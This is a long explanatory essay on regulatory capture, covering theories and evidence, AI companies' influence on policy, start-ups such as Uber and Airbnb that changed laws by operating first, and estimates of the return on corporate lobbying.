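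The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the firms or lobbying practices that deal with it, gives an official a more personal reason to favor a firm. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz show why a future job can work better than a bribe, which is illegal and can't be enforced in court. When a firm openly hires former officials on good salaries, those still in office can see that it rewards people who were friendly to it. Nobody needs to make an explicit deal, so ordinary anti-corruption rules do little to prevent this. Former officials who become lobbyists can also sell their contacts, and economists have measured what those contacts are worth.

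Evidence from American companies is consistent with this account. Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, studied the 500 largest listed firms in each year from 1999 to 2023. Firms lobbied agencies more when those agencies began writing rules that affected them, which fits the idea that lobbying supplies regulators with information. They also lobbied more when agencies investigated them, and those that did often received more lenient treatment. The patterns were stronger at agencies whose staff moved more often to and from the private sector. However, a firm with a good defence may also be more willing to lobby, so lenient treatment does not by itself show that the official was hoping for a job. An official who wants to demonstrate expertise to private employers may even enforce the rules more energetically.

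Models of such bargains tend to predict far more capture than anyone has found. Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Corporations and Regulators*, start from a condition under which both sides gain:

ΔB > t > ΔC

Here B is what a favourable decision is worth to the firm, C is what it would cost the official, Δ is how much the official's help raises the chance of that decision, and t is the reward. If B is $50 million, C is $3 million and Δ is 10 percent, any reward between $300,000 and $5 million leaves both better off. Because firms can gain billions and officials can rarely lose more than their careers, Albino and colleagues expect capture to be widespread. They expect less of it where the public can see the harm, as when contaminated food kills people, and more in the regulation of complex financial products. But the inequality covers only one firm and one official, and a real decision also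 has to survive challenges from rival firms, courts and journalists.

Officials may favor the firms they regulate out of fear as well as for reward. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review focused on utilities, covers models of coercive pressure alongside models based on jobs and information. Dal Bó found the theory much richer than the evidence, which was scarce on both the causes and consequences of capture.

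### What counts as proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that many scholars diagnosed capture too easily. Stigler had proposed inferring a regulation's true purpose from its effects. But every regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them. Carpenter and Moss compare a typical claim of capture to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him arguing with his father a few days earlier.

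They ask for three things before anyone declares an agency captured. The researcher must define the public interest in a way that others could disprove. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this change and caused a good part of it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the laws Congress passed as one measure of the public interest.

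The Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to passing, although Carpenter and Moss have doubts even there. Other famous examples look weaker. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a symbol of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that companies influenced the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor industry by giving it conflicting aims.

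Intent is hard to prove because firms seldom write down that they are working against the public, and Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring such proof may miss real cases. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove, because a regulator who sincerely agrees with an industry looks much the same whether the industry's influence or the merits of its case convinced them.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm and costs $60 million to follow, a net benefit of $40 million. If industry influence reduces that benefit by $30 million, capture is weak, since the public still gains $10 million. If influence reduces it by $50 million, capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the rule. They think weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as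 soon as they found capture, but that is the wrong remedy for a rule that still does more good than harm.

This work contradicts Stigler's thesis that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", as well as the idea that every agency decays with age. Olson's explanation of who organises holds up better, allowing for exceptions such as the environmental laws. Peltzman's compromise also holds up as a general description, because it does not require the industry to win. The evidence is firmest for the limited claim that firms with much at stake lobby the agencies that can help or hurt them, and often gain something.

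### Incumbents and newcomers

Talking about "the industry" can hide a conflict between firms already in a market and those trying to enter it. Suppose a drone safety rule costs $5 million a year to follow, whatever the operator's size. A company that makes 50 million deliveries a year pays 10 cents per delivery. A start-up that makes 500,000 pays $10 per delivery and probably closes. The large company might welcome the rule even though it adds to its costs.

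The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that once large American textile firms had met the government's limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to the rules. He concluded that the cost of compliance now protected them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss respond that rules also last because Congress finds them hard to change or because the public supports them.

Newcomers want the rule repealed or relaxed, and some build their business on attacking it. Incumbents often want the same. Moss and Carpenter believe that firms now weaken regulation, a practice they call corrosive capture, more often than they use it to block rivals. The judge and scholar Richard Posner thinks this change is so great that "capture" is no longer a useful word. He had already called it a poor term in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974).

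The difference affects who will complain. A licence that keeps out competitors gives the excluded firms a strong reason to object, so the public has an ally with money. When an agency quietly stops inspecting, old and new firms may both save money, and the only losers are the people exposed to the danger, who are the scattered households in Olson's argument.

### Capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially open to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers must rely on those companies for expertise. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about capture in the United States with specialists from government, universities and advocacy groups. They held the interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone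 then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

Most of those interviewed did not think US AI policy had been captured yet. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, though that is what most people mean when they accuse AI companies of capture. One expert thought barriers to entry were pointless when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Another said companies had no market position to protect because they had not yet made AI a commercial success, though that has since changed. But a former congressional staffer thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its rivals must spend money to catch up.

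The experts named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems officials think about and which solutions they consider. For example, companies argued that regulation would help China win an AI race, or published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for law. The experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, and funding or otherwise influencing academics in 10. They also gave examples of the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. An aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

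Wei and colleagues add that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. This difference would be useful evidence of intent if outsiders could see it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common cases involved a narrative, above all that regulation stifles innovation. Another large group involved companies breaking or stretching existing law on matters such as copyright and privacy. The count measures how often such tactics appear in press coverage, not how often they succeed. Arguing against regulation is ordinary lobbying unless someone shows that it moved a decision against the public interest, and a company can break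 copyright law without having captured any official.

Information capture is the idea that firms overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

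This counts against the view that AI companies are winning through the public comment process by the weight of their evidence. We can infer little from it about their influence elsewhere, because private meetings leave no comments to collect. A company may also need few citations if officials already treat its engineers as the experts. Tran and colleagues also don't measure whether comments changed any rule. They cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which agencies that referred to a comment left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

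Government decisions in 2026 do not look like those of regulators serving the industry either. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Nvidia waited months for income from export licences it had lobbied for. The companies also disagree with one another and have funded opposing sides in the same elections.

AI companies may face regulators captured by incumbents, because in many markets they are the newcomers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would come under pressure from the businesses and professions that AI threatens, including schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. Stigler thought every occupation wanted a licence that makes it an offence for outsiders to do its work, and several of these already have one. A company selling AI legal advice may face its strongest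 opposition from the lawyers who help decide what counts as practising law.

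## How do start-ups make changing the law part of the business?

A start-up that faces rules written for its competitors can open for business, win customers, and use those customers to get the rules changed, rather than asking for an exception or waiting for them to change. Uber and Airbnb did this in many cities. Pollman and Barry (2017) named the practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, which applies the term to companies for which changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan".

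### What the term covers

Pollman and Barry apply their definition to lines of business rather than whole companies. They count Google's self-driving car project, which needed new laws, but not its search engine. A company can meet the definition without breaking the law, as Google did when it persuaded four states and Washington, D.C., to allow road tests. It can also succeed without a new statute, because it gains as much from a regulator's reliable promise not to enforce a rule as it would from repeal. Pollman and Barry admit that the boundary is a matter of degree, since every company would like friendlier laws.

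Regulatory arbitrage differs from regulatory entrepreneurship in that the company accepts the law as it stands. It changes the form of a transaction, but not the substance, to get better legal treatment. Suppose a rule bans drone deliveries of more than five miles. A firm that lands on a rooftop halfway through a nine-mile trip, so that it counts as two flights, is practising arbitrage, while one that builds a nine-mile service and campaigns against the limit is practising regulatory entrepreneurship. A 2018 review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss new scholarship, pointed out that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

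Defensive lobbying protects a business that is already legal and profitable. American carmakers, for example, have long lobbied against fuel-economy rules that raise their costs, but they did not start out with a plan to repeal those rules. A regulatory entrepreneur has little profit to defend and may have to close if the law stays the same.

### From grey area to new law

The company usually starts selling without asking regulators for permission. It argues that lawmakers could not have had its product in mind when they wrote the rules. Uber, for example, said that taxi laws did not apply to it because it was a technology company connecting drivers with riders. Such arguments are sometimes right, but the company does not wait to find out, and it does not always believe them. Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* recounts that when Lyft and Sidecar began offering rides in drivers' own cars, Uber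 lobbied cities to prosecute them. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, called each Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor", but he decided the law was unclear when Uber launched its own version, UberX.

Next the company grows as fast as it can, a strategy journalists called growing "too big to ban". An app can reach most of a city in weeks, while the city council may need a year to write a rule. Uber cut fares so far in some places that it was in effect paying people to ride, and it went from 60 cities in 2013 to 250 in 2014. Selling below cost is a common way to gain market share, but it also served a political purpose here, because each new rider might complain if the service disappeared.

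When officials do act, the company mobilises its users to put pressure on them. In 2014, Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, and Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of them emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Users of a taxi app are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay silent. Uber overcame this by making it possible to complain in a few taps and by paying to organise the complaints.

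Finally, the two sides settle. Many disputes ended with a trade of concessions, though Pollman and Barry do not include this among the tactics they describe. Kang cites research showing that Uber accepted certain safety and consumer-protection rules while resisting limits on fares and on the number of cars. Uber needed enough cars to offer quick pickups, but it could give way on much else.

Start-ups also do ordinary lobbying throughout. Pollman and Barry describe how Hyperloop Technologies, which wanted to send passengers through vacuum tubes at over 700 miles an hour, put Barack Obama's 2012 campaign manager on its board early on. Its chief technology officer had said he could build the system if somebody else got him the right of way.

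### When it works

Pollman and Barry examine which conditions in the business, the law and the company help this strategy succeed. The business has to add users quickly and cheaply, and be able to reach them. It helps if some users are well off, because studies of American policy find that laws are most likely to change when high earners want them to. It also helps to have users or workers whose stories win sympathy. Uber had professionals who wanted a ride home in the rain and drivers who had struggled to find work.

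Start-ups are more willing to risk fines than prison. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, so mobile payment start-ups have been more cautious. State and local laws make better targets than national ones because campaigns cost less, the company can start where its chances are best, and one defeat does not end the business. Judges, especially those with life tenure, are hard to sway with petitions. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost in federal court and went bankrupt.

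Kang adds that the strategy works only when the government enforces the rule, because competitors and customers who can sue the company themselves do not care how popular it is.

Start-ups have an advantage because they have no established business to risk. Kerr and colleagues found that the cost of starting to lobby keeps most firms out of politics. Venture capitalists will cover that cost, along with heavy losses, if the potential return is large enough. Accounts leaked in 2015 showed that Uber had operating losses of $470 million on revenue of $410 million.

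By these standards, the drone start-up could rally its customers against a city council that refused it a launch site. This would work much less well against the FAA, which applies a national law and can ground the fleet.

### Uber's record in American cities

In 2010, regulators in San Francisco, Uber's first city, ordered the company to stop operating, and it ignored them. Three years later, California created a new legal category for app-based ride companies, with insurance and background-check rules but no cap on the number of cars. By early 2015, according to a news report that Pollman and Barry cite, the approach had worked in about 30 North American markets.

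Miami had some of the strictest rules. Anyone ordering a car other than a taxi had to book at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road anyway. The philosopher Hughes reports in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines there. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a bill that Uber said would force it out. Uber emailed its customers, the chair withdrew the bill within days, and the commission gave preliminary approval, by 10–2, to a rival pro-Uber measure. The county legalised the service that May and dropped many of its rules for taxis too.

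Uber ran a public campaign and a hidden one at the same time in Portland, Oregon. The city did not allow Uber to operate, so in 2014 the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the suburbs. That December it launched in Portland without permission. It advertised a local celebrity, a unicyclist who plays the bagpipes, as its first rider, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition in four hours.

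Uber used a tool called Greyball to deny rides to city inspectors who were trying to gather evidence, as the *New York Times* revealed in 2017. Staff picked out likely inspectors by noting, for example, who kept opening the app near government offices or paid with a card from a police credit union. The app then showed those people cars that did not exist. Portland's investigation found that Greyball had blocked 29 ride requests from its enforcement officers in two weeks. Uber said it had built the tool to protect drivers from fraud and threats, and it banned staff from using it against regulators. Unlike petitions, which put open pressure on officials, Greyball worked only while officials did not know about it.

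In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a temporary limit on the growth of ride-hailing companies while the city studied traffic. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and its users sent more than 20,000 emails in five days. It also added a "de Blasio" option to its app that claimed to show service under the proposed limit and always predicted a 25-minute wait. In television advertisements, drivers described how Uber had improved their lives. The city dropped the plan in July.

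Uber lost three years later, in August 2018, when the city council froze new licences for cars for hire for a year, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars, and told regulators to set minimum pay for drivers. The number of cars for hire in New York had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018. Several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves, and Kalanick had resigned after a series of scandals. Uber again asked its customers to object, but its growth, which had protected it in 2015, was now the main argument against it. New York was the first large American city to impose such a freeze, and later extended it.

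In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft backed a petition that led to a public vote on the rule, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. They lost by 56 percent to 44 in May 2016 and left the city. Smaller companies that accepted the rule took over the market, and surveys found that most residents managed without Uber and Lyft. A year later the Texas legislature took the power to regulate ride-hailing away from cities and dropped the fingerprint requirement. Uber and Lyft returned the day the governor signed the law. One of the companies that had complied, Fare, left Austin within weeks, and another, Fasten, closed in 2018.

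About 40 states had overridden local ride-hailing rules in some way by then. Kang uses Austin to show that the strategy depends on public support, and mentions the state law only in a footnote. But the state law weakens the example, because the companies lost the vote among people who had used the service and then got what they wanted from a legislature that answers mostly to people outside Austin.

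### The leaked files and Proposition 22

In 2022 Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, gave the *Guardian* 124,000 internal records covering 2013 to 2017. The records showed that Uber had planned to spend $90 million on lobbying and public relations in 2016. They also showed that staff had cut off access to company computers during police or regulatory raids at least a dozen times, using what they called a "kill switch". When executives worried that drivers might be attacked if they held a counter-protest in Paris, Kalanick replied that it was worth it because violence guaranteed success. His spokeswoman denied that he had ever suggested Uber should exploit violence against drivers. Uber said it would not make excuses for past behaviour that did not match its present values.

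The files also contain an example of trading concessions. In July 2015, after police had arrested two of its executives, Uber suspended UberPop, its French service that used unlicensed drivers. Its messages describe a "deal" with Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, to make ordinary driver licences easier to get. France cut the training required for a licence soon afterwards. Macron has defended those contacts as part of his job.

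Uber's most expensive campaign was in California. A state law that took effect in 2020 made it much harder to classify workers as independent contractors, and that August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. The companies threatened to shut down in the state, and an appeals court suspended the order hours before the deadline. By then, Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates had written a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt themselves from the law.

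Proposition 22, a California ballot measure, kept app-based drivers as contractors. In return, it guaranteed them 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, though not for time waiting between trips, plus a payment per mile and, for those who drove enough hours, help with health insurance. Uber and other gig companies spent about $205 million on the campaign, a record for a California ballot measure at the time and more than three times what Microsoft spent on federal lobbying from 1998 to 2006. Labour unions and other opponents spent about $20 million. Uber warned customers in its app of longer waits and higher prices if the measure failed. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 59 percent of the vote.

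The legislature could amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths majority, which made it far harder to change than the law it replaced. A judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court largely restored it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

### Where Uber lost or had to comply

Outside the United States, and in one American state with strong labour unions, the results were different.

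| Place | What officials or courts did | What Uber did |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Declined to legalise UberPop | Closed the service in 2015 |
| Denmark | Passed a law requiring taxi meters and seat sensors | Left in 2017 |
| London | Refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and 2019, mainly over safety | Changed its practices and regained the licence in court both times |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that drivers were entitled to basic workers' rights | Began paying holiday pay and guaranteeing the minimum wage |
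| Massachusetts | Sued Uber and Lyft over drivers' status | Settled in 2024: with Lyft, paid $175 million and promised $32.50 an hour for time on trips |

In the Netherlands, operating illegally hurt Uber's chances of changing the law. Hughes cites a study in which the Dutch transport ministry explained that it did not see Uber as a legitimate partner in writing new rules while UberPop kept breaking the existing ones. London's regulator could refuse to renew Uber's licence, a power most American cities lacked when Uber arrived.

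### Airbnb in San Francisco and New York

Airbnb faced rules limiting short stays in ordinary homes until its home city, San Francisco, legalised many of these rentals in 2014. The next year opponents put Proposition F on the ballot, which would have limited each home to 75 nights a year and made it easier for neighbours to sue. Airbnb spent $8.4 million opposing it. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, and television stations carried over 120 minutes of advertising against the measure for every minute in favour. The advertisements featured hosts who needed the money for childcare or elderly parents. Voters rejected Proposition F by about ten points.

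The victory did not last long. In 2016 San Francisco passed an ordinance to penalise platforms that took bookings for unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to make its hosts register. When the deadline came in January 2018, about half of its listings in the city disappeared.

New York went further with a city law that took effect in September 2023. State law had banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days since 2010, but inspectors could rarely find them because listings did not show exact addresses. Under the city law, hosts must register, stay in the home during short visits and take no more than two guests. Platforms may not process payments for unregistered hosts. Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued, but lost. Short-stay listings fell by more than 80 percent within months, and many owners switched to stays of 30 days or longer.

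The effect on housing is less clear. Hughes quotes an estimate that Airbnb may have cancelled out half to three quarters of a year's worth of new housing in New York. Rents kept rising after the law took effect, as Airbnb pointed out, and so did hotel prices. But New York has a severe housing shortage, and the city was renting thousands of hotel rooms to house migrants at the time, so neither trend shows the effect of the law alone.

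### Tesla, DraftKings and Kalshi

Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states forbid in order to protect independent dealers. In some states it opened showrooms despite these laws. Few voters could afford its cars, so it relied more on lobbyists than on users, and spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas. Pollman and Barry note that the laws it won could be very narrow. New Jersey let Tesla open four dealerships but limited the exemption to makers of zero-emission cars that had a state licence before 2014, a condition only Tesla met. Washington State's exemption also covered only Tesla. A later start-up with a cheap petrol car would have had to fight the dealers by itself.

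DraftKings and its rival FanDuel ran paid fantasy sports contests, in which players pick teams of real athletes, and argued that these were games of skill rather than gambling. Each spent more than $100 million on television advertising in 2015. That November, New York's attorney general ordered them to stop, and both responded by pointing to their hundreds of thousands of players in the state. They stopped taking New Yorkers' entries in March 2016, and the state legalised the games that August. The two companies paid $12 million in total to settle claims of misleading advertising. After the US Supreme Court allowed states to legalise ordinary sports betting in 2018, both became licensed bookmakers.

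Licensed bookmakers now face the same kind of challenge from Kalshi, an exchange where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Unlike Uber, Kalshi began by asking permission, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and swaps markets, approved it as an exchange in 2020. Kalshi later sued the commission for the right to offer contracts on elections, and won. In January 2025 it added contracts on sports, using a procedure that lets an exchange certify its own products and sell them unless the commission objects. Several states responded that this was sports betting without a state licence.

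The courts must decide whether the contracts are "swaps", a financial product that federal law regulates, and if so whether federal law displaces state gambling law. Kalshi lost repeatedly in the summer of 2026. On 7 July a federal judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Rejects Kalshi Argument That CFTC Supersedes State Gambling Rules* (2026). That month a federal judge also denied the commission's own attempt to protect Kalshi from Wisconsin's gambling law, according to Dawson's *Federal Judge denies CFTC's bid to shield Kalshi from Wisconsin gambling law* (2026). In August an appeals court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading the sports contracts was gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). In September the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), which covered Ohio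 and Tennessee. The judges found that the contracts were not swaps, and that federal law would not have shielded them from state gambling law even if they were, according to Tupikova's *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026).

Other courts have disagreed. *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split* (ReadWrite, 2026) described conflicting rulings among the appeals courts, and in October a judge in Illinois found that federal law probably overrode the state's licence requirement. *Prediction Markets Should Not Be Subject to Fragmented Regulation* (Chan-Wei, 2026), a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed that decision, arguing that a national market should not have to follow different rules in each state. Alfred (2026), in *Federal Court Says States Can Regulate Prediction Market Sites*, expected the Nevada case to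 go to the Supreme Court.

Pollman and Barry would have predicted trouble for Kalshi, since its fate depends on federal judges who have no reason to care how many customers it has. But Kalshi, like Uber in Texas, moved the dispute to a level of government where it had more support.

### Do these firms inform voters or bypass them?

Kang argues that this kind of lawbreaking can help democracy. In 75 years, New York had raised its number of taxi permits, called medallions, only from about 12,000 to 13,000. The limit protected medallion owners, and hardly anyone else knew about it. If Uber had asked for permission, regulators might have refused before the public had tried the service. Because Uber opened first, people could judge it for themselves, and officials had to decide while voters were watching. A medallion that had sold for more than $1 million in 2013 cost less than $200,000 by 2016,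 and Kang says fares fell and rides became easier to find.

Kang thinks companies sometimes lose disputes over regulation, and sometimes should. The scooter-rental firms Bird and Lime copied Uber in 2018 and had more than ten million rides in about a year, but their scooters blocked pavements. When Santa Monica moved to regulate them, they shut down their service there for a day and urged riders to protest, without much effect. Kang sees such disputes as informal referendums, in which a company gets the rules it wants only if people value what it does.

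A referendum works well only if voters are well informed and a wide range of people are heard. Uber's 25-minute waits were made up, and the advertising on Proposition F was overwhelmingly one-sided. The company mobilises the people who benefit, while the people harmed may not even know each other. Hughes cites a study which found that ride-hailing contributed most to San Francisco's growing congestion between 2010 and 2016, but the people stuck in that traffic had no app prompting them to email the mayor. Jotwell's review raised the related concern that manufactured user support may be just another form of regulatory capture.

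Hughes thinks the strategy is usually wrong even when the new rules are better. Every business relies on the law to stop others from taking its property. Business regulations are part of the same system, because they set the terms on which owners may use their property to compete. A hotel owner who follows the rules is entitled to have competitors follow them too. So a company that breaks those rules while expecting the police to protect its offices is demanding a respect for legal rights that it refuses to give others.

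A company might reply that it breaks the law only to improve it. Hughes answers with the example of Jane, who thinks walkers should be free to cross private land. Instead of campaigning, she starts crossing it and encourages others to join her. If one person in ten follows her, the trespass law stops working, and landowners gain nothing by persuading the other nine. Hughes concludes that a company must obey a regulation when three things are true:

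- it relies on large or complicated property rights of its own;
- well-informed people can reasonably think the regulation just;
- it has a real chance to argue for change through the political process, even a flawed one.

The test allows a business to ignore some laws, such as one requiring racial segregation, because nobody can reasonably defend segregation. Hughes also sees no good-faith defence of a 2014 French law that made app-based drivers return to base between rides unless they had another booking.

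Hughes treats Philadelphia as a hard case. Uber started there in 2014, when it could honestly claim that the law was unclear. A court ruled against it in 2015, but it kept operating until the state changed the rules in 2016. The agency that regulated taxis had a reputation for patronage and seemed to favour medallion owners. Hughes still thinks Uber should have stopped after the ruling, because it had well-connected lobbyists and the state legislature was open to its arguments. Hughes cites the 2016 law as evidence of that openness, but the evidence is weak. Pennsylvanians had by then had two years to get used to the service, and the legislature might have ignored the same arguments in 2014.

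Hughes and Kang both accept that a company may have a fair case for starting while the law is unclear, but they differ over what it may do once a court or regulator has told it to stop. Kang argues that the public needs experience of a service before it can judge it. That argument gets weaker with time. By 2015 Philadelphians knew what Uber was like, and continuing to operate did more to preserve the company's bargaining position than to inform the public. The argument also does not justify Greyball, because officials cannot weigh the public's response to a service while the company is hiding it from them.

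Hughes's argument fits Airbnb better than Uber, since illegal rentals are hard to see. But New York found a way to enforce its rental law by making the platforms check registrations, whereas Hughes assumed that enforcing such laws on individual hosts would take intrusive surveillance. The harm to competitors who obeyed the law is easier to document, as with Fare and Fasten in Austin. In the dispute over Kalshi, the law-abiding competitors are bookmakers that hold state licences and pay state gambling taxes.

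### The firms that nobody remembers

Most of this evidence comes from companies that became famous, so it probably makes the strategy look more effective than it is. Pollman and Barry, for example, inferred what makes the approach succeed from well-known examples. Nobody has counted how many start-ups tried it and failed, or how many with the same advantages asked permission instead and did just as well.

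Some of these ventures are known to have failed. Sidecar offered rides in drivers' own cars before Uber did, in the same legal grey area, and shut down at the end of 2015 because it could not match its competitors' spending. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a 2015 ballot measure, which voters rejected, that would have legalised marijuana and given the group's backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Cherry, an app for ordering a car wash wherever the car was parked, would probably have needed new zoning rules in many cities, but it closed for lack of customers before that mattered. Hyperloop Technologies shut down in 2023 without building a commercial line, despite its political connections.

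Uber and Airbnb also attracted more money than almost any other start-ups of their time. A smaller company that copied their tactics might run out of cash before the fines stopped, and few people outside its city would hear about the failure.

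## What does lobbying return to the firms that pay for it?

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a winning campaign, as the stories of Uber and Airbnb do. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated that American companies gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a tax break that Congress passed in 2004. Researchers who try to estimate what would have happened without the lobbying usually find a gain of a few dollars per dollar spent, and some find none.

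### How a tax break produced the $220 figure

In 2004 the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits at up to 35 percent, but it collected the tax on most foreign profits only when a company brought the money home. Many companies left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act gave them one chance to bring it back with 85 percent of it exempt, which cut the top rate to 5.25 percent. The law was unusually well suited to research because, although tax returns are confidential, companies had to state in their audited accounts how much they had brought home under the Act.

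Alexander and colleagues found 476 companies that gave enough detail, with returning profits totaling $298 billion. They identified 93 of these companies as lobbying for the tax break, according to *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), a blog post that quotes their working paper. The 93 spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $221 for every dollar spent.

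That ratio doesn't measure the effect of the lobbying, because any company with profits abroad could use the law once it passed. The other 383 companies brought home $90 billion and, at the same rate of saving, kept roughly $27 billion they would otherwise have owed, apparently without lobbying for the break. Each of the 93 could have collected the same saving without lobbying, provided the others got the law through. Olson called this free-riding.

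The 93 companies also had more to gain from lobbying than the rest, because they held 70 percent of the money. Alexander and colleagues found that lobbying still went with larger repatriations after they controlled for industry, size, profitability and growth prospects. But a company with $10 billion abroad will both lobby more and bring home more, whatever its lobbyists achieve.

Congress was also receptive. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, explain that the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was raising tariffs every month until Congress repealed it. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, in an election year with a weak job market, and companies competed to suggest uses for the money. Exporters without much profit abroad lobbied instead for a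 manufacturing tax deduction, which Congress also granted in the same Act.

Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft then tried to repeat the success, joining a coalition in 2011 to ask for another tax break on foreign profits. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that the coalition spent $380,000 in its first nine months on two lobbying firms, whose lobbyists included a former congressman. The coalition gave up in March 2012 after spending $760,000 in total, and Congress did not cut the tax on these profits until a general overhaul at the end of 2017. The 2011 campaign returned nothing to the companies, but nobody quotes that result.

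Mazza, who helped produce the $220 figure, told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether such a return was normal. Counting only the winners would overstate the typical return. If twenty companies each spend $1 million on separate campaigns and only one succeeds, winning $30 million, that company gets back $30 for every dollar it spent, but the twenty together get back $1.50 per dollar.

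### From a ratio to a return

The return on lobbying is the gain that lobbying caused, less its cost, divided by its cost. Lobbying seldom settles a decision by itself, so the gain is a change in the odds:

R = (Δp × V − C) / C

V is the decision's value to the firm, Δp is how much the lobbying raises the chance of getting that decision, and C is the cost of the lobbying.

Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a rule that would be worth $1 billion to it, and this raises the rule's chance of passing from 30 percent to 30.2 percent. The expected gain is 0.2 percent of $1 billion, or $2 million, so the expected return is 100 percent. If the rule passes, an observer who divides its value by the lobbying expense will calculate a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The observer would calculate the same ratio if the lobbying had made no difference.

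The $220 figure would therefore be right only if the 2004 tax break had no chance without the 93 companies' lobbying and was certain to pass with it. If their lobbying raised its chance of passing by ten percentage points, their expected return was about $22 per dollar. An increase of less than half a point would have been enough to break even. So the campaign was probably a good investment for the group, even though the published ratio overstates the return.

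The return is harder to judge for a single coalition member. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for the tax break and saved more than $2 billion. To break even, its spending needed to raise the chance that the break would pass by only 0.43 percentage points. But more than fifty companies were already lobbying in one coalition and more than thirty in another, so Eli Lilly's spending may have added little.

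### A second estimate from the same law

Chen and colleagues went back to the 2004 Act to estimate the effect of the political spending itself. They studied 511 American companies that operated abroad and had at least one political action committee. They needed what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects how much a company lobbies but should not itself affect how much money it brings home. They chose the politics of the member of Congress to whom the company had given most in 2001 and 2002. A company whose old ally is a conservative has less need to lobby for lower taxes, because the ally favours them anyway.

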